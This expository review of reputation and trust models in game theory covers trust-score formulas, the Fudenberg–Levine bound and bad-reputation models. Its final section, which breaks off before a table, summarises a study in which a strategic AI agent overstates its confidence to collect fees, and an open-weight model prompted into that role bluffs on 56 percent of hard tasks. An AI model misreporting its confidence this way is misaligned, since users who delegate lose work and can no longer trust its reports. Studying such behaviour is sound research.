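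### Twenty-six years of Renault and Nissan

Pant and Yu also applied the model to the Renault-Nissan alliance. The alliance began in 1999, when Renault invested $5.4 billion, and fell into crisis in November 2018, when its leader, Carlos Ghosn, was arrested in Tokyo. Pant and Yu divided this history into five phases and assigned each a level of cooperation, from 2 units above the baseline in the best years to 3 units below it during the crisis. Simulated trust rose from 0.5 to almost 1, fell to 0.15 within four periods and then recovered to 0.45.

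Pant and Yu gave the simulation 49 out of 60 points for its agreement with the documented history. Many of those points were hard to lose. Fifteen were for trust rising in cooperative phases and falling in the crisis, which the formulas guarantee once the cooperation levels have been entered. Five more were for trust eroding at least one and a half times as fast as it builds, and the erosion rate had been set at three times the building rate. Pant and Yu acknowledge that nobody had measured trust between the companies, so the simulated levels could not be checked against data. They also say the exercise explains known events and does not predict them.

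The inputs are uncertain too. The paper reports that damage falls from 0.95 to 0.45 over 25 periods at a decay rate of 2 percent, but that rate would leave it at about 0.57. In *Trust Dynamics*, the case has different phases, yearly periods, a starting trust of 0.30 and different building and erosion rates, yet the total is again 49 out of 60. The case shows that the formulas can trace a plausible path when someone supplies the history of cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the companies chose that cooperation as equilibrium players would.

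The software's benchmark comes closer to testing strategic behaviour. According to the documentation, trust and earnings had a correlation of 0.55 across 760 experiments with 20 algorithms. Some of this correlation results from the payoffs, which reward cooperation between trusting partners. An algorithm that always contributed the same amount earned an average of 72,494 and ended with trust of 99 percent. One that contributed at random earned 24,939 and ended with 7 percent, though its average contribution was only slightly lower. Because the trust score gives shortfalls more weight than good acts, irregular behaviour destroys trust even when it is adequate on average. The benchmark does not report whether any of these algorithms was a best response to its partner, which an equilibrium would require.

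### The Trust-Building Game

Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025), in *The Trust-Building Game*, use a simpler score. In each period a trust builder, such as a new brand, decides whether to send a costly signal of reliability, and a partner decides whether to trust. Both see the score T, which follows

new T = λT + (1 − λ)s,

where s is 1 if the builder sent a signal and 0 otherwise. The partner trusts whenever T reaches some threshold. A high λ represents a long memory. If T starts at 0 and the threshold is 0.5, one signal is enough when λ = 0.3, but the builder needs seven in a row when λ = 0.9.

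In Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman's model, sending a signal reduces the builder's payoff by c. If the partner trusts in the same period, the builder also receives a benefit B, which is larger than c. A builder who sends no signal gets 0, so a trusted builder does better by signalling, which yields B − c, than by stopping, which also lowers T. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman nevertheless state as a theorem that the builder should signal while trust is low and stop once it is high, because cooperation is then assured.

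Below the threshold, signalling is an investment. If the builder needs n more signals to reach the threshold, the investment is worthwhile when βⁿB is at least c. (The paper uses δ for β.) For example, if the builder needs seven more signals and β = 0.9, the benefit B has to be at least 2.1 times the cost c.

The partner's threshold is harder to justify. The partner gains only by trusting when the builder signals and gets 0 otherwise, so trusting never leaves the partner worse off. If the builder is signalling in order to reach the threshold, the partner would do better to trust at once. Trust therefore can't build up gradually in a Markov perfect equilibrium, the concept that Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman adopt. Adding a loss from misplaced trust would not change this, because a partner who knows the builder's strategy also knows when a signal is coming. Doubt about the builder's type would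 give the partner a reason to wait, but the model excludes such doubt by design.

### Can the score be a belief in disguise?

A second theorem in *The Trust-Building Game* is that no one-to-one mapping exists between T and a belief about a fixed type. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman argue that their game has no hidden type, that the builder controls T directly, and that no prior or likelihood enters the formula. These points hold for their game, but they do not rule out another game in which a Bayesian belief follows the same path as T.

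In one such game, the builder is either reliable or unreliable, and T is the probability observers assign to the reliable type. A reliable builder sends a signal with probability λT + 1 − λ, and an unreliable one with probability λT. With λ = 0.9 and T = 0.5, these probabilities are 55 and 45 percent. Bayes' rule then raises T to 0.55 after a signal and lowers it to 0.45 after none, exactly as the formula does. The two agree for every T strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

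The construction works for any score between 0 and 1 that rises after one action and falls after the other. One example is Pant and Yu's formula at T = 0.8, R = 0 and D = 0.5, with a partner who is always one unit above or below the baseline. If T is treated as the probability that the partner is honest, its changes match Bayes' rule when honest partners exceed the baseline 95.5 percent of the time and opportunists do so 86.6 percent of the time.

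A fixed rule can be read as Bayes' rule with a built-in assumption about how each type behaves. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, that assumption has to match what the types choose to do, but a fixed rule keeps the same assumption when payoffs change, when the last round approaches, or when players learn how the score works.

### When counting is correct

The best-known fixed rule is a count of successes. Suppose that a partner succeeds in each deal with the same unknown probability, and that every value of that probability is equally likely at first. After k successes in n deals, Bayes' rule puts the chance of success in the next deal at

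(k + 1)/(n + 2).

A partner with eight successes in ten deals scores 9/12, or 0.75. These systems are called *beta reputation systems*, after the beta distribution that describes the remaining uncertainty about the partner. Pant and Yu cite a survey by Jøsang and colleagues that covers them. The fixed rule is exactly Bayesian here because the partner's behaviour does not depend on the score, the date or anyone's strategy.

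Because the count assumes a constant probability, the order of successes and failures carries no information and does not matter. Order does matter in Pant and Yu's formula, where a shortfall followed by a good act takes trust from 0.8 to 0.589, and the reverse order takes it to 0.582. The constant probability also means that each new deal moves the count less than the one before, since it adds to a growing body of evidence. The rule in the Trust-Building Game always gives the latest action the same weight, which makes more sense if the partner's reliability changes over time and makes old evidence out of date.

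The count becomes unreliable when sellers behave strategically. In the two-round trust game with p = 0.3 and β = 0.9, suppose the second buyer relies on it. An honoured first deal gives a score of 2/3, so she pays. Opportunists foresee this, so they all honour the first deal and cheat in the second round, earning 2.8 each. The buyer expects an honoured deal two thirds of the time but gets one only 30 percent of the time, and loses 0.4 on average. A buyer with consistent beliefs would keep p at 0.3 and refuse to pay.

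A longer record can make the error worse. If opportunists honour nine deals in order to cheat in the tenth, the score reaches 10/11, or 91 percent, just before the tenth deal, while the true chance that it will be honoured is still 30 percent.

Changing what the formula measures can create other weaknesses. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, firms respond to the difference between a partner's contribution and that partner's recent average. If a firm cuts its contribution from 10 to 5 and stays there, this signal is negative at first. It returns to zero once the higher contributions drop out of the average, even though the firm still contributes half as much as before.

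Counting works again if play has settled into the equilibrium and the second buyer counts only second deals that follow an honoured first one. But that record stays accurate only while sellers behave the same way. For example, if buyers began paying more often after an honoured deal, more opportunists would honour the first one.

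## What a patient player gains over the one-shot outcome

A repeated game may have many equilibria, but a patient player can sometimes be sure of a minimum payoff in all of them. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved such a result for a long-lived player who faces short-lived opponents, in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. Economists call this result the Fudenberg–Levine bound.

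### At most six refusals

Suppose the seller in the trust game packs either the goods or an empty box before he knows whether the buyer will pay, and all later buyers learn which he packed. The payoffs are the same as before, so both players get 0 if the buyer refuses. The static benchmark is still refusal, because an opportunist with any chance of being paid prefers to pack the empty box. The game continues forever with a new buyer in each period, β is 0.99, and the prior probability that the seller is a commitment type who always honours is 0.01.

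Let x be the probability that a buyer expects the seller to honour, averaged over the seller's types. Paying earns her 2x − 1 on average, so she refuses only if x is at most 1/2. If the seller then honours, Bayes' rule raises p to p/x, which is at least 2p. If p starts at 0.01, six such periods raise it to at least 0.64. A seventh would raise it above 1, which is impossible, so at most six buyers can refuse a seller who always honours.

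Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, proves the general version. If opponents respond well whenever the expected probability of the commitment action exceeds some threshold, that probability is at or below the threshold in at most ln(prior)/ln(threshold) periods. Here the prior is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, so the bound is ln(0.01)/ln(0.5) ≈ 6.6, or at most six whole periods.

An opportunist can always choose to honour every deal. In the worst case the first six buyers refuse and all later ones pay, which is worth

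β⁶/(1 − β) = 0.99⁶ × 100 = 94.1.

The patient player's equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much. Playing the static equilibrium forever would earn him 0, and honest trade in every period would earn 100. The table gives the guaranteed payoff as an average per period, which is the total multiplied by 1 − β.

| Prior | Most refusals | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
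| 0.01 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

This argument does not depend on what buyers believe after an unexpected action. If buyers give the always-honest type positive prior probability, an unbroken record of honouring also has positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies to it. The bound therefore holds in every Nash equilibrium, and so in every version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It also holds if buyers suspect more unusual types, such as a seller who honours for ten years and then cheats, because x already includes them. If buyers give the always-honest type zero probability, permanent refusal can still be an equilibrium.

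The average of 1 that the bound approaches is the seller's *commitment payoff*, or *Stackelberg payoff*, the most he could earn by publicly binding himself to an action before the buyer chooses. Mailath traces the name to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied leaders and followers in 1934. If the seller could instead commit to a probability of honouring slightly above one half, buyers would still be willing to pay and he would earn almost 1.5. He can also secure this higher payoff through reputation, provided that buyers think he might be a type who randomises in this way.

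### When refusal hides conduct

In the original trust game, the seller acts only after the buyer pays. If a buyer refuses, later buyers learn nothing about the seller, so p can stay at 0.01 forever. The same problem affects an AI agent whose results people see only after delegating a task to it. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when players do not move simultaneously. Pei (2020) states in *Trust and Betrayals* that in games like the trust game, the patient player's lowest equilibrium payoff is 0 even with commitment types.

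Strict rules on beliefs do not solve the problem. In one example, every buyer refuses to pay. If one did pay, an opportunist would cheat, and later buyers, now certain that he is an opportunist, would trade with him under grim-trigger strategies. Cheating would then bring him 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. If he honoured, buyers would think he was an honest seller and pay until he cheated. This would bring him 100 if he never cheated. He therefore prefers to cheat, so a buyer who expects honouring with probability 0.01 is right to refuse.

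In this equilibrium, a proven opportunist does better than a suspected one. If buyers never pay a seller who has cheated, the equilibrium disappears for β above 1/2. When p is above 1/2, buyers pay however they expect opportunists to behave, so the seller can collect at least 2. Suppose p is between 1/4 and 1/2 and a buyer refuses. She must expect honouring with probability at most 1/2, so an honoured deal would raise p above 1/2. An opportunist would then get at least 1 + 2β from honouring and only 2 from cheating. He would certainly honour, so the buyer should have paid. The same reasoning applies between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on down to any positive p. Trust is therefore still possible when conduct is hidden, but hidden conduct also allows equilibria without trust that the counting argument would otherwise exclude.

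### A buyer who stays

The bound also relies on each buyer caring only about the current period. A long-lived buyer may refuse even when she is sure the seller will honour, because she worries about what her payment would lead to. Mailath explains that such a buyer can become confident about the seller's action without becoming confident about his type.

In another version of the game with boxes, a single buyer stays forever, both players have β = 0.99, and p is 0.01. In one equilibrium, both types of seller honour in every period, but the buyer pays only in even-numbered periods. The seller earns 49.7, about half of what short-lived buyers would guarantee him.

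If the buyer paid in an odd period, she would gain 1 immediately, but an opportunist would then send an empty box in the next period, when she refuses to pay, revealing his type. They would then switch to a pattern in which she always pays and he cheats her every third time. Allowing for the small chance that he is honest, her total from paying early would be 33.7, against 49.7 from waiting. The threat is credible because the new pattern is worth 134 to the opportunist, while passing for honest would be worth 100. If he cheats at any other time, or if she refuses to pay under the new pattern, trade ends for good.

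Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, explain that when equally patient players move simultaneously and see each other's actions, reputation results hold only in special classes of game. In other games, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each at least what they could secure alone. Atakan and Ekmekci restore a strong result for some of these games by assuming that the player building a reputation sees the opponent's actions only through noise. The noise occasionally triggers every punishment by accident, so the opponent learns how the reputation builder really responds. Their results do not cover the trust game.

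Reputation can still have value when players are equally patient. In a standard bargaining model, each side's reputation is the probability that it is a type who never gives in, and the side with the weaker reputation sometimes concedes at once. If the two reputations are 0.2 and 0.1, this happens with probability 1 − 0.1/0.2, or one half. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) extend the model to a central player in two disputes at once, such as a government negotiating with two groups of creditors. If the government concedes to one group, the other also learns that it is flexible. The central player never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and it does worse if its reputation lies between those of its opponents.

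### Reputations that run out

Buyers now observe the seller's conduct only through a noisy public signal. After each period, the signal is good with 90 percent probability if the seller honoured and 40 percent if he cheated, whether or not the buyer paid.

If everybody knows the seller is an opportunist, noise limits what he can earn. Cheating a paying buyer gains him 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal from 10 to 60 percent. To deter him, a bad signal must reduce his later payoffs by at least 2. But a seller who always honours still gets a bad signal in 10 percent of periods, which lowers his payoff by 0.2 per period on average. His average payoff therefore cannot exceed 0.8.

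A small chance that the player is honest removes this limit on an opportunist's payoff. Fudenberg and Levine extended their bound to noisy signals in 1992, and it guarantees a sufficiently patient opportunist an average payoff close to 1 in every Nash equilibrium. Reputation here rules out bad equilibria and also gives the opportunist more than he would get in the best equilibrium with a known type.

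Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, this reputation is temporary. Buyers facing an opportunist eventually learn his type, so p converges to 0. Mailath explains that if p stayed positive, buyers would have to be unable to tell the types apart, so they would expect both to honour and would always pay. An opportunist would then gain by cheating occasionally, because a few extra bad signals would hardly affect his reputation. But then buyers would be wrong to expect both types to behave alike, which contradicts equilibrium.

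The two theorems are compatible because the bound concerns payoffs measured from the start of the game, for a fixed prior and increasingly patient sellers, while the disappearance result concerns what happens after a very long time for a fixed β. With β = 0.99, the periods after the first 300 carry only 5 percent of the total weight, so a seller who earned 1 in each of the first 300 periods and 0.8 afterwards would still average 0.99. A more patient seller puts more weight on later periods, so his reputation has to last longer to bring him the same average.

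The bound requires only that the opportunist be *able* to honour forever. In equilibrium he does better by sometimes cheating buyers who trust him, which gradually uses up his reputation. When buyers see conduct perfectly, a single cheat would reveal him, so he may prefer to honour forever and keep p above 0.

A model can explain lasting reputations only if something renews the uncertainty. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists several possibilities from earlier work, including competition between long-lived players, types that change over time and opponents with short memories. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) describes a model of changing types by Mailath and Samuelson, in which a competent firm tries to distinguish itself from an inept one that never makes an effort. If the firm's type never changes, the competent firm makes no effort in any Markov equilibrium. If nature draws a new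 type every period, past quality gives no information about the current firm, so the competent firm again makes no effort. At intermediate rates of change, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes an effort, provided the cost of effort is low enough.

### Misread signals and incomplete records

Vong (2026) argues in *The fragility of reputation effects* that a tiny misunderstanding by buyers can eliminate the gain from reputation. Suppose buyers think an honest seller would produce good signals 91 percent of the time, although no seller can exceed 90 percent. Vong's main theorem implies that, as this error shrinks to zero, a very patient opportunist can earn no more than a known opportunist could, which is 0.8 in this example.

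The argument is partly correct. If buyers expect opportunists to honour, a record with 90 percent good signals fits an opportunist slightly better than the honest seller they imagine, so the estimate p drifts down by a factor of ten about every 3,900 periods. But these buyers still pay, because they expect both types to honour.

Buyers whose payoff depends on the signal refuse only if they expect a good one at most 65 percent of the time, so a 90 percent rate is strong evidence of honesty by comparison. If the seller always honours, log p rises on average at least 280 times as fast when buyers refuse as it can fall in other periods. Since p cannot exceed 1, buyers can refuse him in fewer than 0.4 percent of periods in the long run, and a patient opportunist can average more than 0.99 by always honouring. The theorem therefore cannot be right as stated. Vong uses similar reasoning to prove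 another result in the paper, about errors that leave the bound intact. With a larger error, such as buyers expecting 99 percent good signals from an honest seller, the calculation would allow refusals in up to 86 percent of periods.

Buyers' uncertainty about what the signals mean is also a serious problem. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, give the example of environmental labels, some of which are genuine certificates and some of which are worthless. In their model, good conduct under one system of monitoring can produce exactly the same signals as bad conduct under another. No amount of evidence then changes the relative probability of these two explanations. If buyers initially think the bad-conduct explanation is sufficiently more likely, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which they never buy, and the firm earns 0 however patient it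 is.

Deb and Ishii recover the bound by adding commitment types that alternate between actions that reveal how the monitoring works and actions that buyers value. These types must keep returning to the revealing actions, because using them only at the beginning is not generally enough.

Several related papers change what buyers can see of the record.

- **Erasable records.** In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a firm can delete its latest action at a lower cost than that of supplying high quality. Building a reputation still makes sense but takes so long that the returns vanish, even if only a small fraction of firms can delete records.
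- **Short records.** *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) considers buyers who see a limited number of recent actions. If they do not know the order of those actions, a patient seller can secure his commitment payoff however short the record is. An earlier model in which buyers did see the order had an equilibrium with the lowest possible payoff.
- **Learning from other buyers.** In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), slow learning can wipe out the gains from reputation no matter how patient the seller is.

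### The mechanic who avoids the right repair

Reputation can also leave everyone worse off than in the one-shot game. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which the wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. Wolitzky explains the model with a mechanic who faces a series of one-time customers. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which.

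Suppose the right repair gives the customer 1, the wrong one gives −2, and not hiring gives 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, which gives the customer −0.5 on average. Customers see which repairs the mechanic did earlier, but not which ones the cars needed.

In a single encounter, a good mechanic makes the right repair. A customer who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the mechanic is good expects a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, so she hires. She would refuse only if she thought the probability of a bad mechanic was above 2/3.

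In the repeated game, each engine a good mechanic replaces makes him look worse. If good mechanics repair honestly, a bad one is twice as likely to replace the engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After four replacements in a row, the probability that he is bad rises from 10 to 64 percent. After a fifth it would be 78 percent, and nobody would hire him again.

A good mechanic has replaced four engines, and the fifth car needs a new one too. An honest repair gives him 1 today and nothing afterwards. A tune-up gives him −2 today but proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does one. If customers then always hire him, he gets −2 + β/(1 − β), which is more than 1 when β is above 3/4. A patient mechanic therefore does the tune-up whatever the car needs.

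The fifth customer expects this. Either type of mechanic would now ignore what her car needs, so she would lose 0.5 on average, and she refuses to hire him. The fourth replacement would then end the mechanic's career, so a good mechanic would avoid that one too, and the fourth customer also refuses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though 90 percent of mechanics are good.

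This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, the mechanic may sometimes find work, but his payoff still approaches 0 as β approaches 1. Adding a commitment type who always makes the right repair helps only if that type is common enough. Wolitzky reports that when both commitment types are rare, the honest one must be vastly more common than the bad one to help.

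Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable if customers also have long-run objectives. A returning customer could accept one unnecessary tune-up in order to find a good mechanic. Long-lived opponents can therefore help sustain the mechanic's reputation, even though they weakened the seller's reputation in the trust game.

### When every seller is tempted

Most of these results assume that some seller would never cheat. In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei (2021) instead assumes that every type of seller gains from cheating a buyer who has paid, but some gain less than others. The buyer moves first, as in the original trust game.

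Suppose any seller earns 2 from cheating, while an opportunist earns 1 from honouring and a low-cost seller earns 1.6. The low-cost seller replaces the honest one, so p is now the probability that the seller is low-cost. Pei finds the highest equilibrium payoff for each type when the seller is very patient. In this example, those payoffs, averaged per period, are as follows.

| Seller | Best payoff if type is known | Commitment payoff | Best payoff if type is hidden |
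|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Opportunist | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Both commitment payoffs come from honouring half the time, which is just often enough for buyers to pay. The low-cost seller cannot reach his commitment payoff because there is no better type for him to imitate. Buyers trust him only if he honours with positive probability, so honouring every time must be one of his best strategies, and that earns him at most 1.6.

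An opportunist profits by cheating while buyers expect the low-cost seller to honour often enough. He does best by imitating a low-cost seller who honours half the time. But if buyers always paid this low-cost seller, the seller would earn 1.8, more than the 1.6 he can get in equilibrium, so buyers must pay only 1.6/1.8, or 8/9, of the time. An opportunist who imitates him therefore earns 8/9 × 1.5 = 1.33.

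Hidden information thus raises the opportunist's best payoff from 1 to 1.33, but not to 1.5. That payoff approaches 1.5 as the low-cost seller's temptation disappears. If the low-cost seller got 1.9 from honouring, for example, the opportunist could earn 1.46.

In the equilibria Pei constructs, sellers build up their reputations and then exploit them by cheating. At first both types randomise, with the low-cost seller honouring more often, so p rises after an honoured deal and falls after the seller cheats. Once p is close to 1, an opportunist is certain to cheat, and can then rebuild his reputation by honouring deals again. This phase ends when p reaches 1 or the seller has cheated too often. From then on buyers learn nothing, and each period ends in either an honoured deal or a refusal.

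In any equilibrium with payoffs close to the highest, no type of seller follows the same rule in every period. This casts doubt on commitment types that randomise in the same way forever, since a seller with ordinary incentives would not do this. Pei's approach cannot rule out equilibria in which buyers always refuse, but models with commitment types cannot rule them out either when a buyer's refusal hides the seller's conduct.

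### Starting small

Buyers in these games must trust the seller fully or not at all. In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) let the person who trusts choose how much to risk. In each period a principal, such as a manager, sets the stakes between 0 and 1, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. For each unit at stake, cooperation earns each of them 1. If the agent betrays, the relationship ends, the agent receives a private gain g and the principal loses c.

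With β = 0.9, cooperating forever at full stakes is worth 10 to an agent. Agents with g up to 10 are therefore good types, who can cooperate forever, and the rest are bad types, who will betray at some point. Suppose that 10 percent of agents are good, that the others all have g close to 20, and that c is 5. If the relationship began at full stakes, every bad agent would betray immediately, because betraying at once would bring about 20 and waiting one period would bring about 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The principal would expect 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 from trusting an agent, and so would not trust anyone.

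Gradually rising stakes make trust possible. Suppose a sixth of the remaining agents betray in each period. The principal then breaks even, expecting 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0 per unit at stake, and after 13 periods only good agents are left. For some bad agents to betray while others wait, they must be indifferent between the two, which requires

next stakes / current stakes = (g − 1)/(βg).

For g = 20, the stakes must rise by 5.6 percent per period. If they rose faster, every bad agent would wait for a bigger prize, and if they rose more slowly, every bad agent would betray immediately. The stakes have to start at about one half to reach 1 in the fourteenth period.

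When bad agents differ in how much they gain from betrayal, those with the most to gain leave first. The stakes then rise more slowly, by only 1.9 percent per period when g is 12. Hua and Watson prove that an equilibrium with some trust exists for any mix of types that meets their technical conditions, however rare good agents are. If the principal could choose only stakes of 0 or 1, no such equilibrium would exist when good agents were rare enough. They use weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium as their formal definition, but note that their equilibria can also satisfy stronger conditions on beliefs.

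The stakes can rise in many ways in equilibrium, but some depend on plans that the principal would later want to change. Suppose the plan is for all bad agents to betray in the first period and for the stakes to rise slowly afterward. Once the bad agents have betrayed, the principal knows that any remaining agent is good and wants to move to full stakes immediately. Bad agents who foresaw this would wait to betray. Hua and Watson therefore require that the principal never gain by skipping ahead or stalling. Several equilibria satisfy this condition, but as the periods become shorter they converge to a single path, on which the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum. Hua and Watson also cite an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which people who could choose the stakes of a two-period prisoners' dilemma started small.

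## An AI agent that reports its own confidence

Someone deciding whether to hand a task to an AI agent can find out how good the agent is only by using it, just as a customer can find out how good a mechanic is only by hiring him, but the agent can influence the decision by reporting how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) works out the equilibria of this situation, then puts a language model in the agent's role and compares its reports with the theory.

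### The game

In each of two rounds, a user has a task that is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always succeeds and costs 0.5 in effort, or pay an AI agent a fee of 0.1 to attempt it. Before she decides, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85 percent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 percent chance. It then reports high or low confidence. The user sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates. (These numbers come from the experiment, but the theorems are more general.)

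The agent's type has two parts, honesty and ability. An honest agent is a commitment type that always reports truthfully, while a strategic agent sends whichever report will earn it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80 percent of tasks easy, while a less able agent finds 20 percent easy. As before, p is the probability that the agent is honest (h in the paper), and μ is the probability that it is able.

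Delegating an easy task gives the user 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, which is 0.25 more than she gets by doing it herself. Delegating a hard one gives her 0.05, which is 0.45 less. She therefore wants to delegate only easy tasks, but the agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds.

The user considers only the current round, while the agent cares about both rounds. Arghal and colleagues put a weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second, so the weight of the second fee relative to the first is β = (1 − δ)/δ. β can exceed 1 because the second round represents the rest of a longer relationship.

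### A joint belief as the state

The solution concept is Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so players act on the current belief π, which assigns a probability to each of the four combinations of honesty and ability.

- **Sequential rationality.** At every π and after either report, the user's decision maximises E[her payoff this round | π, report]. At every π, for either ability and either kind of task, the strategic agent's report maximises E[fee now + β × fee next round | π, task, ability].
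- **Belief consistency.** Wherever possible, the user updates π by Bayes' rule using the equilibrium strategies. Her evidence is the report and, if she delegated, the result.

A single report can move the two reputations in opposite directions. Suppose that p = 0.7, μ = 0.5 and strategic agents always report high. Out of 100 agents, the 35 honest ones with easy tasks report high, and so do all 30 strategic ones. A high report lowers p to 35/65, or 0.54, but raises μ to 0.66, because able agents have more easy tasks. A low report raises p to 1, because only honest agents report low, but lowers μ to 0.2.

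The state must include more than p and μ. After the high report, 80 percent of the remaining honest agents are able but only half of the strategic ones are, and the user needs to track this correlation between honesty and ability. In earlier models where the audience's trust determines what it learns, including the one with the mechanic, the type had only one dimension.

### When a high report is worth acting on

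In the final round a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect. If the user delegates only after high reports, it always reports high. Her decision then depends on the *trust index*,

Ψ = Pr(the task is easy) / Pr(the agent is strategic and the task is hard),

which is the number of high reports from easy tasks for every bluff. She gains 0.25 from each easy task and loses 0.45 on each bluff, so delegating pays if Ψ is at least 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. With p = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, there are 50 easy tasks for every 15 bluffs, so Ψ is 3.3.

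The final round has four possible regimes.

- **Distrust** (Ψ below 1.8). The user rejects both reports in every equilibrium.
- **Conditional trust** (Ψ at least 1.8). There is an equilibrium in which she delegates after a high report and not after a low one.
- **Blind trust.** In part of the conditional-trust region, there is also an equilibrium in which she delegates whatever the agent reports. This requires a strong reputation for ability and real doubt about honesty, since an agent known to be honest would send a low report only about a hard task.
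- **The boundary** (Ψ exactly 1.8). She is indifferent after a high report and may delegate with any probability.

### Why truthful reporting is not an equilibrium

If the user expects strategic agents to report truthfully in the first round, she takes every high report to mean an easy task and attributes any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can then report high, collect the fee and fail without looking dishonest.

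Bluffing also improves the agent's reputation for ability. With p = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, a high report raises μ to 0.8 and a low one lowers it to 0.2. The low report also lowers Ψ to 1.57, so the user would not delegate in the second round either. If β = 3, bluffing earns the equivalent of 1 + 3 = 4 fees, while telling the truth earns none.

The general proof is similar. If reports are truthful, the agent's future payoff depends on its report and not on how hard the task was. Agents with easy and hard tasks then face the same choice, so they will report differently only if they are indifferent between the reports. They are indifferent only if a low report brings a future gain equal to the fee it gives up. But a truthful low report makes the agent look less able, so it brings no such gain, and in the final round there are no future payoffs to gain.

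### What one failure costs

Some bluffing is therefore unavoidable. To find out how much, Arghal and colleagues consider a user who delegates only after high reports. They work out what she would believe after seeing an agent succeed or fail if strategic agents always reported high, and use these beliefs to divide the conditional-trust region into three parts. The table gives the payoffs, in fees, of a strategic agent with a hard task.

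| Region | Trust survives a failure? | Trust survives a success? | Payoff from bluffing | Payoff from reporting low | Always bluffs if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | yes | yes | 1 + β | β | any β |
| Fragile | no | yes | 1 + 0.15β | β | β is below 1.18 |
| Exposed | no | no | 1 | β | β is below 1 |

The patience threshold in the fragile region is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, because a bluff on a hard task fails 85 percent of the time. With μ = 0.5, the user distrusts the agent when p is below 0.44. The agent's reputation is fragile when p is between 0.44 and 0.88, and robust above that. At these payoffs, the exposed region is a thin strip near p = 0.85 and μ = 0.025.

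A patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs some of the time, because a failure would cost too much if strategic agents always bluffed and nothing if they never did. With p = 0.7, μ = 0.5 and β = 3, they bluff on 33 percent of hard tasks. A failure then brings Ψ to exactly 1.8, where the user is indifferent and forgives the failure 61 percent of the time. A bluff is worth 1 + 3 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.61) = 3 fees, the same as a low report. As in the two-round trust game, greater patience changes how often the user forgives but not how often the agent bluffs.

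At some other beliefs, the user becomes indifferent after a low report instead, because that report makes the agent look less able. This happens at p = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, where strategic agents bluff on 65 percent of hard tasks.

### Reading the report backwards

An agent can also under-report by claiming low confidence on an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the report only if they outnumber honest ones. Under-reporting therefore requires p below 1/2.

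In one of the paper's examples, p = 0.3, μ = 0.7 and β = 3. Strategic agents report low on every easy task and high on 58 percent of hard ones. About two thirds of low reports then come from easy tasks, so the user delegates after a low report and rejects a high one. An agent with a hard task may report high so that the user turns it down and never sees it fail.

But the same beliefs also support an equilibrium in which the reports have their ordinary meaning. By the paper's formulas, strategic agents in this equilibrium report "high" on every easy task and on 71 percent of hard ones. The two equilibrium conditions therefore do not even determine whether an agent will overstate or understate its confidence. To predict over-reporting, an analyst also has to assume that the user takes "high" to mean high confidence.

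### What the theorems assume

The model assumes that there are two rounds, that the user never delegates in order to learn, and that the agent knows its exact chance of success. Able and less able strategic agents follow the same reporting rule. The characterisation leaves out a negligible set of borderline parameter values.

A selection rule excludes any final-round equilibrium if another would be strictly better for both players. Without this rule, the user could reject both reports in the final round even when Ψ is above 1.8. Arghal and colleagues show that the threat of such rejection after a high first-round report can make truthful reporting an equilibrium in the first round, although the agent is then indifferent between the two reports.

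The limit of two rounds matters most in the robust region. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, one failure leaves Ψ at 2.1, so the user still trusts the agent. If strategic agents always reported high, a second failure would reduce Ψ to 0.65. In a three-round game, the first failure would therefore leave the agent one failure away from losing the user's trust, so bluffing might no longer be harmless to the agent.

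### A language model in the agent's role

The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt gave the payoffs, the user's beliefs and the true chance of success, and described the model as a strategic, able agent that should maximise its fees over two rounds. Arghal and colleagues combined 25 pairs of p and μ with four discount values and asked for 20 reports on each kind of task for every combination, about 4,000 in all, with nobody playing the user.

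The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of easy tasks and 56 percent of hard ones. The prompt assigned it a strategic role, so the 56 percent measures how often it bluffs in that role, not how often it would exaggerate without such instructions. The table gives its bluffing rate on hard tasks.

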